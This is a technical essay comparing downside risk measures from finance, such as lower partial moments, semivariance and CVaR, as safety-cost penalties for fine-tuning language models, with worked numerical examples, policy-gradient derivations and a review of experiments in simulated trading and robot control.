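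If $X$ dominates $Y$ in the second degree, $X$ has at least as high a mean and, for any fixed target and any order of one or more, no higher a lower partial moment. An investor who ranks portfolios by mean and partial moment, using a single fixed target and such an order, therefore never contradicts second-degree dominance. In *Semivariance and Stochastic Dominance* (1974), Porter proved for order two that every portfolio that is efficient by mean and semivariance about a fixed point is also efficient by second-degree dominance, except for ties in both mean and semivariance. Fishburn extended the result to other orders.

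Orders below one lack this guarantee. The certain loss of \$10 dominates the gamble in the second degree, because its average shortfall is never higher at any target. With a target of zero, however, the probability of a shortfall is 100% for the certain loss and 50% for the gamble, so an investor who minimizes that probability takes the gamble.

Mean-variance rules can fail even the first-degree test. Suppose one asset returns 1% for certain and another returns 1% or 5% with equal probability. The second asset never returns less than the first, and half the time it returns more. It has a mean of 3 and a variance of 4, so an investor who maximizes the mean minus the variance scores it at −1 and prefers the certain asset, which scores 1. The second asset scores lower because its chance of a gain increases its variance. Unser notes that variance agrees with the accepted definitions of increasing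 risk only for quadratic utility or for distributions that two moments describe completely, such as the normal.

Measuring shortfalls from the mean rather than from a fixed target removes only part of the problem. *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models* (Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, 1999) measures risk by the standard semideviation, the square root of the semivariance about the mean. It shows that maximizing the mean minus a multiple of this semideviation respects second-degree dominance if the multiple is at most one. In the two-asset example, the second asset has a mean of 3% and a semideviation of about 1.41, which comes entirely from its below-mean outcome of 1%. It scores 1.59 and beats the certain asset when the multiple is one, but scores 0.17 and loses when the multiple is two, even though it is never worse than the certain asset.

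### What optimizing a partial moment does

A risk measure that respects dominance can still allow dangerous portfolios. Berkelaar and Kouwenberg worked out how an investor with Fishburn's utility would trade continuously in the same kind of complete market as the manager with a VaR limit. They measured the shortfall in final wealth and did not allow wealth to fall below zero.

At order one, the investor compares the price of wealth in each state with its benefit. An extra unit of wealth is worth $1+k$ below the target and 1 above it. In states where wealth is very expensive relative to the state's probability, the investor buys none and ends with nothing. In states with moderate prices, the investor buys exactly enough to reach the target. In cheap states, each extra unit is worth more than it costs, however many the investor already has, so the investor wants an unlimited amount. The problem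 then has no solution, so Berkelaar and Kouwenberg had to add a cap beyond which further wealth has no value. With the cap, final wealth is always zero, the target or the cap for any order from zero to one.

When the order is above one, the investor accepts small shortfalls in the moderately priced states and uses the savings to protect wealth in more of the bad states. At any finite order, the investor can still lose everything in the most expensive states, but the set of states where this happens shrinks as the order rises.

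Linear utility above the target also leads to gambling. Suppose the interest rate is zero, the target is 100 and the investor has 110. Holding 100 in cash rules out any shortfall, and the investor is risk-neutral with the other 10. A ticket that costs 10 and pays 11,000 with probability one in a thousand has an expected value of 11, so the investor buys it and almost always loses the 10. Dert and Oldenkamp had found this in a simpler model and called it the casino effect.

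The share of wealth in stocks is V-shaped over a wide middle range of wealth, with its lowest point around the level where the investor is protecting the target. The share rises above that level because investors are neutral to risk, and below it because investors with an order below one seek risk. Investors who minimize the semivariance also hold more stock as they become poorer, because below the target their relative risk aversion falls as wealth falls, but they do so less aggressively. A closer deadline raises the share in stocks further at high and low wealth.

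Fat tails in stock returns, a common reason for adopting downside measures, made the investor hold more stock at most levels of wealth. Negative skewness had the same effect on an investor who minimized the probability of a loss, except at intermediate wealth, where the investor wanted protection and held less. Berkelaar and Kouwenberg stress that these strategies minimize the downside measure for a given mean, and that limits on short selling would restrain the most extreme positions. They doubt that practitioners who use the measures know about the gambling these strategies involve.

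In ordinary portfolio selection, the choice between variance and lower partial moments often makes little difference. *Downside Loss Aversion and Portfolio Management*, a study in Management Science, compared portfolios based on each measure and found them nearly the same when returns were close to normal. This is because the mean and standard deviation describe a normal distribution completely, and at a given mean, a smaller standard deviation lowers the average shortfall below any target. The portfolios differed significantly only when returns had large left tails, as the bond's do in the example above. According to the study, this fits industry practice, which relies on mean-variance theory for equities but not for fixed income.

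### The orders people seem to use

Laughhunn and colleagues estimated the order for 224 business managers from the United States, Canada and Europe. A computer program asked each manager to choose between a certain loss of $d$ and a gamble that lost $2d$ with probability $p$ and otherwise gave an outcome that made the two means equal. If the manager was indifferent, then $d^n = p\,(2d)^n$, which gives $n = \log(1/p)/\log 2$. Indifference at $p = 0.7$, for example, implies an order of about 0.51. Similar choices covered orders above one.

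When no loss threatened the firm, 71% of the managers sought risk below the target, which implies an order below one. The researchers then told 75 of them that losing \$20 million could bankrupt their company, and offered choices that included that loss. In response, 64% switched to avoiding risk. So a single order doesn't describe how these managers treated losses of every size.

Fishburn and Kochenberger (1978), in *Two-Piece Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, examined 30 utility functions that earlier researchers had measured, mostly for business people. Most were convex below the target and steeper there than above it. The median ratio of the slope below the target to the slope above it was 4.8. In Fishburn's utility at order one, this ratio is $1+k$, so the median corresponds to a weight of $k = 3.8$.

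Second-degree dominance assumes risk aversion everywhere, so it does not represent people with convex utilities for losses. Chow links partial moments to prospect stochastic dominance, a rule that does. On the loss side, this rule amounts to capping every loss at some size and comparing the averages. The better option's average loss must be no larger than the other's at every cap. Losses beyond the cap all count the same, which suits people for whom each further unit of loss matters less.

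Unser studied how people perceive risk rather than how they choose. In the experiment, 199 business students at the University of Bamberg rated the risk of eight hypothetical stocks from 0 to 100. Each stock had 52 weekly prices, starting at 100. The stocks had almost the same variance but differed in mean and in the shape of the distribution. Average ratings ranged from 39.6 to 63.1, so variance could not explain the differences.

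| Measure | Correlation with risk ratings |
|---|---:|
| Order 0, target 100 | 0.263 |
| Order 1, target 100 | 0.165 |
| Order 2, target 100 | 0.114 |
| Order 1, target at the mean | −0.250 |
| Order 2, target at the mean | −0.221 |
| Standard deviation | −0.156 |

The probability of ending below the starting price correlated best with the ratings, although Unser had expected higher orders to do better. The correlation was still weak, and it was lower when students saw price charts (0.193) than when they saw histograms (0.332). The correlation for the standard deviation means little, because the stocks had similar standard deviations. Unser also found that gains above the starting price tended to lower perceived risk, an effect that no lower partial moment can capture.

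### Target, order and weight in fine-tuning

With the sign changed for a cost score, a developer who adapts Fishburn's model to fine-tuning would maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \;-\; k\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-t,0)^n\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $R$ is now the reward. The mean rectified cost is the case with order one and target zero. Fishburn's investor takes both the mean and the shortfall from the same return, whereas the developer takes the mean from the reward and the excess from the cost. Simply substituting $-C$ for the return in Fishburn's utility would keep the average cost in the objective. Harmless responses would then earn credit for extra safety, and safety compensation would return.

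Zero is the natural target for a cost model trained with safety labels. For a cost model trained only on rankings, the developer has to find a target by checking scores against human judgments. The policy's mean cost is a poor target, because if every response became five points more harmful, the semivariance about the mean would stay the same.

Any fixed target also lets the policy use up its safety margin, much as the investor with 110 gambles the surplus of 10. With a target of zero, replacing a response scored −6 with one scored −0.1 incurs no penalty, so training will favor the replacement for a small gain in reward. Cost models misjudge some responses near zero, which is a reason to set a stricter target, such as −1.

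The order fixes how many mild harms equal one severe harm. With a target of zero, a response that the cost model scores at 4 counts the same as one response scored at 1 under order zero, four under order one, and 16 under order two. Higher orders therefore depend more on the cost model's numerical scale. If a high score partly reflects certainty that a response is harmful, order two may put most of its weight on the most clearly harmful responses instead of the most severe ones. The low orders measured among managers are weak guidance here, because they came from losses that the managers' firms could absorb, and most of the managers who faced possible bankruptcy switched to higher orders.

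The meaning of the weight $k$ depends on the order and on the scale of the cost scores. Doubling every cost score and the target doubles the order-one moment, quadruples the order-two moment and leaves the shortfall probability unchanged. Even on a fixed scale, the same $k$ gives penalties of very different strength at different orders. Suppose $k/\beta$ is 0.5, the target is zero, and a harmful response has the same reward as a harmless one. If the harmful response's cost score is 4, then in the policy that maximizes the objective, order one divides its odds relative to the harmless response by about 7, and order two divides them by almost 3,000. If its cost score is 0.5, the factors are 1.28 and 1.13, so order two is the weaker penalty. An experiment that compares orders has to tune the weight separately for each one, because otherwise its results will mix the effect of the penalty's shape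 with the effect of its strength.

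## Three sets of responses scored by each penalty

Suppose three models each give 100 responses, and one cost model scores all 300 responses. The target is zero, so a response with a positive score counts as harmful.

- Model A gives 90 responses at −4 and 10 at +1.
- Model B gives 98 responses at −4 and 2 at +8.
- Model C gives 50 responses at −12 and 50 at −1.

All three would meet an average-cost limit of −3, the stricter of the two limits in Safe RLHF. Which model ranks as safest depends on which of the other measures is used.

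| Measure | A | B | C | Safest to least safe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Mean cost | −3.5 | −3.76 | −6.5 | C, B, A |
| Variance | 2.25 | 2.82 | 30.25 | A, B, C |
| Order 0: shortfall probability | 10% | 2% | 0% | C, B, A |
| Order 1: mean rectified cost | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 | C, A, B |
| Order 2: semivariance about the target | 0.10 | 1.28 | 0 | C, A, B |
| CVaR of the worst 10% | 1 | −1.6 | −1 | B, C, A |

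### Why the rankings differ

Model C has by far the highest variance, although none of its responses is harmful. Its variance comes from the 11-point gap between its very safe responses and its barely safe ones. If the 50 responses at −12 all rose to −1, the variance would fall to zero, and a developer who minimized variance would count the change as an improvement.

A and B swap ranks between penalties because B's harmful responses are rarer but worse. The shortfall probability depends on the number of harmful responses, which is 10 in A and 2 in B. The order-one penalty adds up the excesses, which total 10 points in A and 16 in B. The order-two penalty adds up their squares, which total 10 in A and 128 in B. The models tie at an order of about 0.77, where one response with an excess of 8 points counts as much as five with an excess of 1.

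C's scores of zero depend on where the target is set. In a cost model trained like the one in Safe RLHF, a cost of −1 still corresponds to a 27% chance that annotators would call the response harmful. If costs are interpreted this way, annotators would call about 13 of C's responses, 9 of A's and 4 of B's harmful. A developer who accepts this interpretation should set the target below −1.

CVaR makes B look safer than C. The worst tenth of B's responses are the two at +8 and eight at −4, which average −1.6, while the worst tenth of C's are all at −1. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses CVaR to avoid safety compensation, but in B the responses at −4 still offset those at +8 within the tail.

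The amount of offsetting depends on the tail fraction $\alpha$. With a tail of 2%, B's CVaR is 8 and B is the worst of the three. B looks safer than A once the tail exceeds 4.8%, and it looks safest of the three when the tail is between 8% and about 66%. So a developer needs a rough idea of how rare the harmful responses are before choosing $\alpha$.

Setting negative scores to zero before averaging the tail stops them from offsetting positive ones. The CVaR of $\max(C,0)$ for the worst 10% is 1 for model A, 1.6 for model B and 0 for model C. These values are ten times the order-one moments because no model has more than ten harmful responses. Cont, Deguest and He proposed a family of such loss-based measures in 2013, which Föllmer and Weber (2015) describe in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*.

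### The weight on each response

The policy-gradient identity implies that each measure gives every response a weight, and that training lowers the probability of responses whose weight is above average. The table shows the weights for each kind of response in the three models.

| Measure | Weight | A: −4 | A: +1 | B: −4 | B: +8 | C: −12 | C: −1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean cost | $C$ | −4 | 1 | −4 | 8 | −12 | −1 |
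| Variance | $(C-\text{mean})^2$ | 0.25 | 20.25 | 0.06 | 138.3 | 30.25 | 30.25 |
| Order 0 | 1 if $C>0$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Order 1 | $\max(C,0)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Order 2 | $\max(C,0)^2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | $\max(C-\text{VaR},0)/\alpha$ | 0 | 50 | 0 | 120 | 0 | 0 |

Under the variance penalty, C's two kinds of response have equal weights, so training doesn't make either kind more likely. With 51 responses at −1 and 49 at −12, the weights would be 29.1 and 31.5 respectively, and training would make the safest responses less likely.

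The CVaR weight subtracts the current VaR from the cost. For an ordinary average, a developer may subtract any constant, but *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* shows that for CVaR only the VaR works. The worst tenth always holds a tenth of the responses, so when training removes one response from it, another at the VaR takes its place, and the improvement is the difference between their costs.

Applying the ordinary gradient to the worst 10% of samples instead gives an estimate that stays wrong however many samples the developer draws, and the paper gives an example in which the error can be arbitrarily large. In model B, this shortcut would give a weight of 80 to each of the two responses at +8, −40 to each of the eight responses at −4 that happen to fall in the tail, and 0 to each of the other 90 responses, which have the same cost of −4. The paper derived its formula for continuous costs,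 and *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (Tamar, Chow and colleagues, 2015) showed that it also holds for discrete ones.

Because the VaR depends on the policy, the weights shift during training. Suppose C changes until 95 of its responses are at −12 and 5 are at −1. The VaR drops from −1 to −12, and the weight on each response at −1 rises from 0 to 110. That is almost as large as the weight on B's severely harmful responses, although a response at −1 is harmless. A partial moment with a target of zero gives responses at −1 a weight of 0 both before and after the change.

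The moving threshold can also rise too high. If 15 of A's responses, instead of 10, were at +1, the VaR would be 1. No response would exceed it, so CVaR would put no weight on the harmful responses. Estimating the VaR from a small batch of responses adds sampling problems.

### CVaR as a minimum over thresholds

CVaR is the minimum of $\nu + \mathbb{E}[\max(C-\nu,0)]/\alpha$ over all thresholds $\nu$, as Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (1999). The second term is a partial moment of order one, divided by $\alpha$, with its target $\nu$ chosen by the minimization instead of fixed in advance.

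Raising $\nu$ by a small amount $\delta$ adds $\delta$ to the first term and subtracts $\delta\,P(C>\nu)/\alpha$ from the second. These changes cancel when a fraction $\alpha$ of the costs lies above $\nu$, which makes $\nu$ the VaR. The next table gives the value of the expression for the three models, with $\alpha=10\%$.

| Threshold $\nu$ | A | B | C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.8 | −1 |
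| −4 | 1 | −1.6 | 11 |
| Minimum (CVaR) | 1 | −1.6 | −1 |

At a threshold of zero, each value is the order-one moment divided by $\alpha$, and B comes last. B comes first only when the minimization lowers its threshold to −4, far below the level at which a response becomes harmful. For A, every threshold from −4 to +1 gives the same value. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that the minimizing thresholds always form an interval whose left end is the VaR.

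CVaR is the minimum over $\nu$, so it can't exceed the value at $\nu=0$. A developer who keeps the mean rectified cost below 0.05 therefore keeps the CVaR of the worst 10% below 0.5. The reverse doesn't hold, because B has a negative CVaR and still gives harmful responses.

The formula also lets an optimizer search for the decision and the threshold together, without first computing the VaR. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's portfolio problem, with a sample of possible returns, this search becomes a linear program. Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to a language model. They subtract the KL penalty from the reward, apply the mirror image of the formula to the low end of the result, and train a small network alongside the policy to predict the threshold.

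Rockafellar and Uryasev show that if the loss is convex in the decision, as it is for a portfolio, the joint problem is convex and every local minimum is a global one. This guarantee does not carry over to policies. An investor's holdings do not affect the probabilities of the returns, but a policy consists of probabilities, which multiply the excess over $\nu$ in the formula, so the joint problem is no longer convex. Liu and colleagues therefore prove that their algorithm converges to a stationary point, which need not be the best policy.

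### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a penalty $f(C)$ that does not change with the policy, the best policy has an explicit formula. Take one prompt $x$ and choose the probabilities $\pi(y\mid x)$ to maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\Big[R(x,y) - k f(C(x,y)) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

The probabilities must add up to one. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing, so the derivative with respect to $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the same number $\mu$ for every response:

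$$R(x,y) - k f(C(x,y)) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \beta = \mu.$$

Solving for the probability gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(R(x,y)-k f(C(x,y)))/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the formula for the plain reward, and the penalty simply lowers the reward of each response by $k f(C)$.

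Suppose a reference model can give four responses to a prompt, all with the same reward, and $k/\beta=1$. A response at +1 then has the same penalty under every measure in the table, so the columns are easy to compare.

| Cost score | Reference | Mean cost | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −12 | 40% | 99.97% | 45.8% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| −4 | 40% | 0.03% | 45.8% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
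| +1 | 10% | under 0.001% | 4.2% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| +8 | 10% | under 0.001% | 4.2% | 0.004% | under 0.001% |

Order zero multiplies the weight of each harmful response by $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, so the two stay equally likely. Order one multiplies the weight of the response at +8 by $e^{-8}$, about 0.0003, and order two multiplies it by $e^{-64}$. Under all three, the two harmless responses remain equally likely because neither is penalized. More generally, the odds between two harmless responses with equal rewards are the same as in the reference model.

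The mean cost removes more harm than any of the partial moments at this weight, but it also removes almost every response at −4. It multiplies the odds of a response at −12 over one at −4 by $e^8$, about 3,000, so a harmless response at −4 would need a reward $8\beta$ higher to keep its original odds. If the response at −12 is a refusal and the one at −4 is a useful answer, the policy almost always refuses.

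### When the weights depend on the policy

Variance and CVaR do not fit the formula directly, because their weights depend on the whole distribution of costs. For CVaR, the penalty on a response is $\max(C-\nu,0)/\alpha$, where $\nu$ must be the VaR of the policy that the formula produces. The developer has to solve for the policy and $\nu$ together, and there may be several solutions. There are three for the same four responses with $\alpha=10\%$ and $k/\beta=0.1$.

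| Threshold $\nu$ | −12 | −4 | +1 | +8 | Objective divided by $\beta$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 44.4% | 44.4% | 11.1% | 0.01% | −0.21 |
| −4 | 49.96% | 49.96% | 0.08% | under 0.01% | 0.18 |
| −12 | 99.97% | 0.03% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.28 |

In every row, the threshold is the VaR of that row's policy. The reference model has a VaR of 1, so a developer who starts from it and alternates between updating the policy and the threshold stops at the first row. There, the response at +1 is slightly more likely than before training. The last row has the highest objective, and its policy loses nearly all the harmless responses at −4, as happened with the mean cost.

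The variance penalty is $(C-m)^2$, where $m$ is the mean cost of the resulting policy. If $k/\beta=1$, one solution produces the response with cost +8 almost every time, since a policy that is always equally harmful has no variance. Solutions centred on −4 and −12 have higher objectives, but the variance term itself does not favour them.

### Coherent measures of risk

Finance has its own test of whether a risk measure is sensible. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties and called a measure coherent if it has them all. For costs, they are:

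- **Monotonicity:** if one cost is at least as high as another in every possible outcome, its risk is at least as high.
- **Translation invariance:** adding a constant to every cost adds the same constant to the risk.
- **Positive homogeneity:** doubling every cost doubles the risk, and likewise for any other positive factor.
- **Subadditivity:** the risk of the sum of two costs is at most the sum of their risks.

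| Measure | Monotone | Translation-invariant | Homogeneous | Subadditive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CVaR | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean plus semideviation, multiple of at most one | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| VaR | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mean plus variance | No | Yes | No | No |
| Order 0, target zero | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Order 1, target zero | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
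| Order 2, target zero | Yes | No | No | No |

In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) argue that robots should use coherent risk measures with two further properties. CVaR and the mean cost both qualify. The paper lists translation invariance among the properties that mean plus variance lacks, but mean plus variance does have this property, because adding a constant to every cost raises the mean by that constant and leaves the variance unchanged.

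Mean plus variance is not monotone, so this penalty can fall when responses become more harmful. For model C, it would fall from 23.75 to −1 if every response at −12 rose to −1.

Subadditivity lets a developer check parts separately. Suppose a user asks two unrelated questions, and each answer has an 8% chance of a harm score of 1 and otherwise scores 0. The VaR at the 10% level is 0 for each answer. The chance that at least one answer is harmful is about 15%, so the VaR of the total is 1, and the conversation is unacceptable even though each answer is acceptable on its own. The CVaR is 0.8 for each answer and 1.06 for the total, which is below the sum of 1.6. Majumdar and Pavone report that in 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk.

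The property means less when the parts cannot occur separately. Majumdar and Pavone give the example of a humanoid robot whose total penalty is the sum of a penalty for leaning and a penalty for looking away from a target. A developer who adds together a toxicity score and a privacy score for the same response is in a similar position.

A coherent measure also protects against changes in the prompts, because it equals the highest expected harm score over some set of alternative probability distributions. For CVaR at 10%, the set contains every distribution that makes no response more than ten times as likely as before. In model B, the worst of these distributions raises the share of responses at +8 from 2% to 20%, for an average of $0.2\times 8 - 0.8\times 4 = -1.6$. A developer who expects harmful requests to become more common after release may want this guarantee, though it still concerns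 an average in which safe responses offset harmful ones.

No measure can be both coherent and downside-only. Coherence includes translation invariance, which requires the risk to fall by one whenever every response becomes one point safer, even if all of them were already harmless. Föllmer and Weber explain why this makes sense for a bank. They define risk as the capital a bank must add to make a position acceptable, so each dollar it adds reduces the remaining amount by a dollar. Developers have no reserve of safety that can make up for a harmful response after the fact. Majumdar and Pavone also assume that costs are in money, but a cost model's scores are not.

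Föllmer and Weber show how to build a translation-invariant measure from a partial moment. The measure is the smallest amount by which every cost would have to fall for the moment to meet a fixed limit. With a limit of 0.05 on the order-one moment, the amounts are 0.5 for A, 5.5 for B and −1.1 for C, so every cost in C could rise by 1.1 points and C would still meet the limit. This measure still ranks A ahead of B and also gives C's safety margin. It is convex, though generally not coherent.

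Coherence concerns only the diversification of a portfolio, which also differs from randomization in a policy. An investor who puts half the money into each of two assets receives the average of their returns, and a loss on one can cancel a gain on the other. A policy that behaves like B half the time and like C otherwise gives one response or the other, never an average of the two. *Risk Measures on P(R) and Value At Risk with Probability/Loss function* (2012) draws this distinction between mixing distributions and diversifying a portfolio.

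Mixing B and C in this way gives a CVaR of −0.1, worse than B's −1.6 or C's −1. The worst tenth of the mixture contains B's harmful responses and C's responses at −1. In B alone, the rest of the worst tenth was responses at −4, which offset the harm. A policy that behaved like B on one prompt and like C on another would meet a CVaR limit of −0.5 on each prompt but exceed it on the two prompts pooled. Majumdar and Pavone describe a planning problem with the same reversal, in which a plan's CVaR is acceptable in every state that could follow the first step but unacceptable at the start. Partial moments with a fixed target avoid this problem because they are plain averages, so a limit that holds on every prompt also holds on the pool. The pool's order-one moment, for example, is 0.08, halfway between B's 0.16 and C's 0.

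## Variance, semivariance and partial moments in training experiments

Most experiments that train a policy against a variance, semivariance or partial moment use simulated trading or robot control. They can show whether an optimizer still works with such a penalty, but not how the penalty affects generated text. For language models, one recent method penalizes the variance across several scores for the same response, and another penalizes the standard deviation of harm across responses as part of a statistical test.

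### Shortfalls that build up over many steps

A simulated trader or robot acts many times in each episode and receives a reward after every action. Its return is the sum of those rewards, with later ones usually discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. The average return equals the average next reward plus $\gamma$ times the average return from the next step on. Actor-critic methods train the policy, or actor, alongside a second network, the critic, which predicts these averages. Because the averages are related recursively, the critic can be trained after every step instead of only at the end of the episode.

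A partial moment of the return has no such recursion. Suppose the target is 0, there is no discounting, and the first step loses 2. In one case the later steps gain 2 for certain, and in the other they gain 0 or 4 with equal probability. In both cases the later steps have a mean of 2 and no shortfall of their own. But the total is 0 in the first case, with no shortfall, and −2 or 2 in the second, with an average shortfall of 1. The partial moment of the later rewards therefore doesn't determine the partial moment of the total. The algorithm could track how much of the target remains, but the critic would then have to learn a value for every possible remainder.

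Spooner and Savani (2020), in *A Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm with Downside Risk Constraints*, replaced the exact moment with an upper bound. For any two numbers, $\max(a+b,0)\le\max(a,0)+\max(b,0)$, a property called subadditivity. They split the target into a part $\tau_R$ for the next reward and a remainder for the later ones. The shortfall of the total is then at most the sum of the shortfalls of the parts. Applying this at every step gives a bound $\varrho$ with a recursion:

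$$\varrho(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(\tau_R-R,\,0) + \gamma\,\varrho(s',a')\big].$$

Here $R$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. The formula is an ordinary average return with each reward replaced by a shortfall, so a critic can learn it with standard methods. In the example, the bound is 2 in both cases, although the true values are 0 and 1. The argument works only for order one. With order two, for example, two shortfalls of 1 add up to 2, which gives 4 when squared, but the sum of their squares is only 2.

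Most language-model fine-tuning avoids the difficulty because the cost model scores each response once, when it is complete. Chittepu and colleagues note that RLHF traditionally uses this single-step formulation, in which the reward equals the return. The partial moment is then an average of $\max(C-t,0)^n$, and the policy-gradient identity applies to it directly, for any order $n$ and without a bound.

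The difficulty returns if a developer adds up harm scores across a conversation's turns or an agent's actions, and the bound may then suit the developer better than the exact moment. Suppose the first answer has a harm score of 3 and the second a score of −3. The total is zero, so the conversation adds nothing to the exact moment with a target of zero, even though the second answer doesn't undo the first one's harm. The bound still includes the 3 from the first answer.

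### Semideviation and partial moments in simulated trading

The first of Spooner and Savani's three tests reuses a problem from Tamar and colleagues, who trained a trading policy to pick one of three assets. The steady and volatile assets have normally distributed returns. The long-tailed asset follows a Pareto distribution, so its return never falls below 1 and is occasionally very large. The last two columns of the table show each asset's mean minus its standard deviation, and its mean minus its semideviation below the mean.

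| Asset | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus standard deviation | Mean minus semideviation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Steady | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Volatile | 4 | 6 | −2 | −0.24 |
| Long-tailed | 3 | Infinite | −∞ | 1.64 |

Tamar and colleagues write the volatile asset's distribution as $N(4,6)$. Their policies' choices are consistent with 6 being the standard deviation, as the table assumes, but not the variance.

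The policy trained with the standard deviation settled on the steady asset, even though the long-tailed asset has first-order stochastic dominance over it. This happened because the long-tailed asset's rare, very high returns make its standard deviation infinite. The policy trained with the semideviation chose the long-tailed asset. The flaw in symmetric measures, which penalize spread on the good side, therefore changed what a policy learned. The policies chose among three simulated assets, a far simpler task than choosing among texts.

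Spooner and Savani trained policies on the same problem with partial moments of orders one and two. Each choice earns a single reward, as a response does in fine-tuning, so they needed no bound. Both policies settled on the long-tailed asset after about 5,000 samples. They report that the earlier method needed about 100,000, but the methods differ in learning algorithm as well as risk measure.

Their other two tests involve many steps, so they use the bound in place of the true partial moment. In one, a simulated investor divides money between cash and an asset that may default. When they loosened the limit on the bound, the trained policies had higher mean returns, larger true partial moments and worse worst-case outcomes. Limiting the bound therefore controlled the true partial moment. In the other, an investor decides over as many as 200 steps how much to consume and how much to put into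 a risky asset. The target was the investor's current wealth. Tighter limits lowered both mean consumption and the average shortfall, and training met the limit every time. Neither test involves language. Both compare stricter and looser limits on the same measure, so they don't show that a partial moment works better than variance or CVaR.

### What the semideviation gradient rewards

Tamar and colleagues also derived a policy gradient for the semideviation. For a cost $C$ with mean $m$, the semideviation is $S=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\max(C-m,0)^2]}$. Differentiating it gives

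$$\nabla_\theta S = \frac{1}{2S}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-m,0)^2\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big] - \frac{1}{S}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-m,0)\big]\,\nabla_\theta m.$$

The first term makes responses with above-average costs less likely. The second term appears because the mean changes during training, and its minus sign means that raising the mean lowers the semideviation. Minimizing the semideviation alone could therefore push a policy toward more harm.

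The first term in the formula that Tamar and colleagues published is twice as large as it should be, because their proof treats a constraint as independent of the policy when it is not. For example, if the cost is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, the semideviation is $\sqrt{p}\,(1-p)$. At $p=0.5$, the semideviation falls at a rate of 0.35 as $p$ rises, but the published formula gives a rate of zero. In their trading test, the policy still reached the asset with the highest score.

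Adding the mean cost to the semideviation prevents the push toward harm, but the objective is then no longer downside-only, because very safe responses can still offset harmful ones. In the earlier comparison's set of 98 responses at −4 and two at +8, lowering the cost of a below-mean response by one point reduces the mean plus one semideviation by about 86% as much as it reduces the mean alone.

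### Nine measures of spread compared

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison, in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*. They trained policies to maximize the average return minus $\lambda$ times a measure of the spread of returns, and tried nine measures in four simulated environments.

In a maze, the shortest path crosses a square with a random reward, and a longer path avoids it. The researchers drew that reward from a normal, Pareto or uniform distribution, or from one they built to contain outliers. In LunarLander, a spacecraft that lands on the right half of the ground receives an extra random reward with a standard deviation of 100. Two simulated robots, InvertedPendulum and HalfCheetah, receive noisy rewards in one region of their track. A risk-averse policy is easy to recognize in every environment because it avoids the noisy rewards. The researchers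 ran each method with ten random seeds.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Average squared distance from the mean | Unstable, often with no usable policy |
| Semivariance | The same, counting only returns below the mean | Unstable, often with no usable policy |
| Standard deviation | Square root of the variance | Better than variance, but inconsistent |
| Semideviation | Square root of the semivariance | Strong except in HalfCheetah |
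| Mean deviation | Average distance from the mean | Strong except in HalfCheetah |
| Mean-median deviation | Average distance from the median | No clear risk aversion in LunarLander or InvertedPendulum |
| Gini deviation | Half the average distance between two independent returns | Reliable throughout |
| CVaR deviation | Mean minus the average of the worst fraction | Reliable throughout |
| Inter-quantile range | Distance between a high and a low quantile | Mixed, and in the maze very sensitive to $\lambda$ |

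In LunarLander, policies trained with CVaR deviation, Gini deviation, mean deviation or semideviation landed on the quiet side more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 60% for those trained with standard deviation or mean-median deviation.

Luo and colleagues attribute the failures of variance and semivariance to the squared terms in their gradients. If an episode's return differs from the mean by 100, as is common in the noisy half of LunarLander, its weight is 10,000 under the variance and 100 under the mean deviation, so a few episodes can dominate an update. In the maze, the gradients for variance and semivariance fluctuated far more than those for the other measures, and the researchers struggled to find settings that worked.

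The result is weak evidence against penalizing only the downside. The gradient of the semideviation $S$ is the gradient of the semivariance divided by $2S$, so the two penalties push a given policy in the same direction. Training went well with the semideviation but not with the semivariance, which suggests that the problem is the size of the steps. A partial moment of order two with a fixed target is likely to have a similar problem, because its weights are also squares.

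The gradient of semivariance about the mean is also harder to estimate than the gradient about a fixed target, because it contains the product of the average shortfall below the mean and the gradient of the mean itself. Estimating both averages from the same episodes biases their product, because their errors are correlated. Squaring a sample average causes the same problem. If a fair coin scores 0 or 1, the square of the true mean is 0.25, but the average over two tosses is 0, 0.5 or 1, and its square averages 0.375. Luo and colleagues therefore split each batch at random and estimated one average from each half, which leaves fewer episodes for each estimate.

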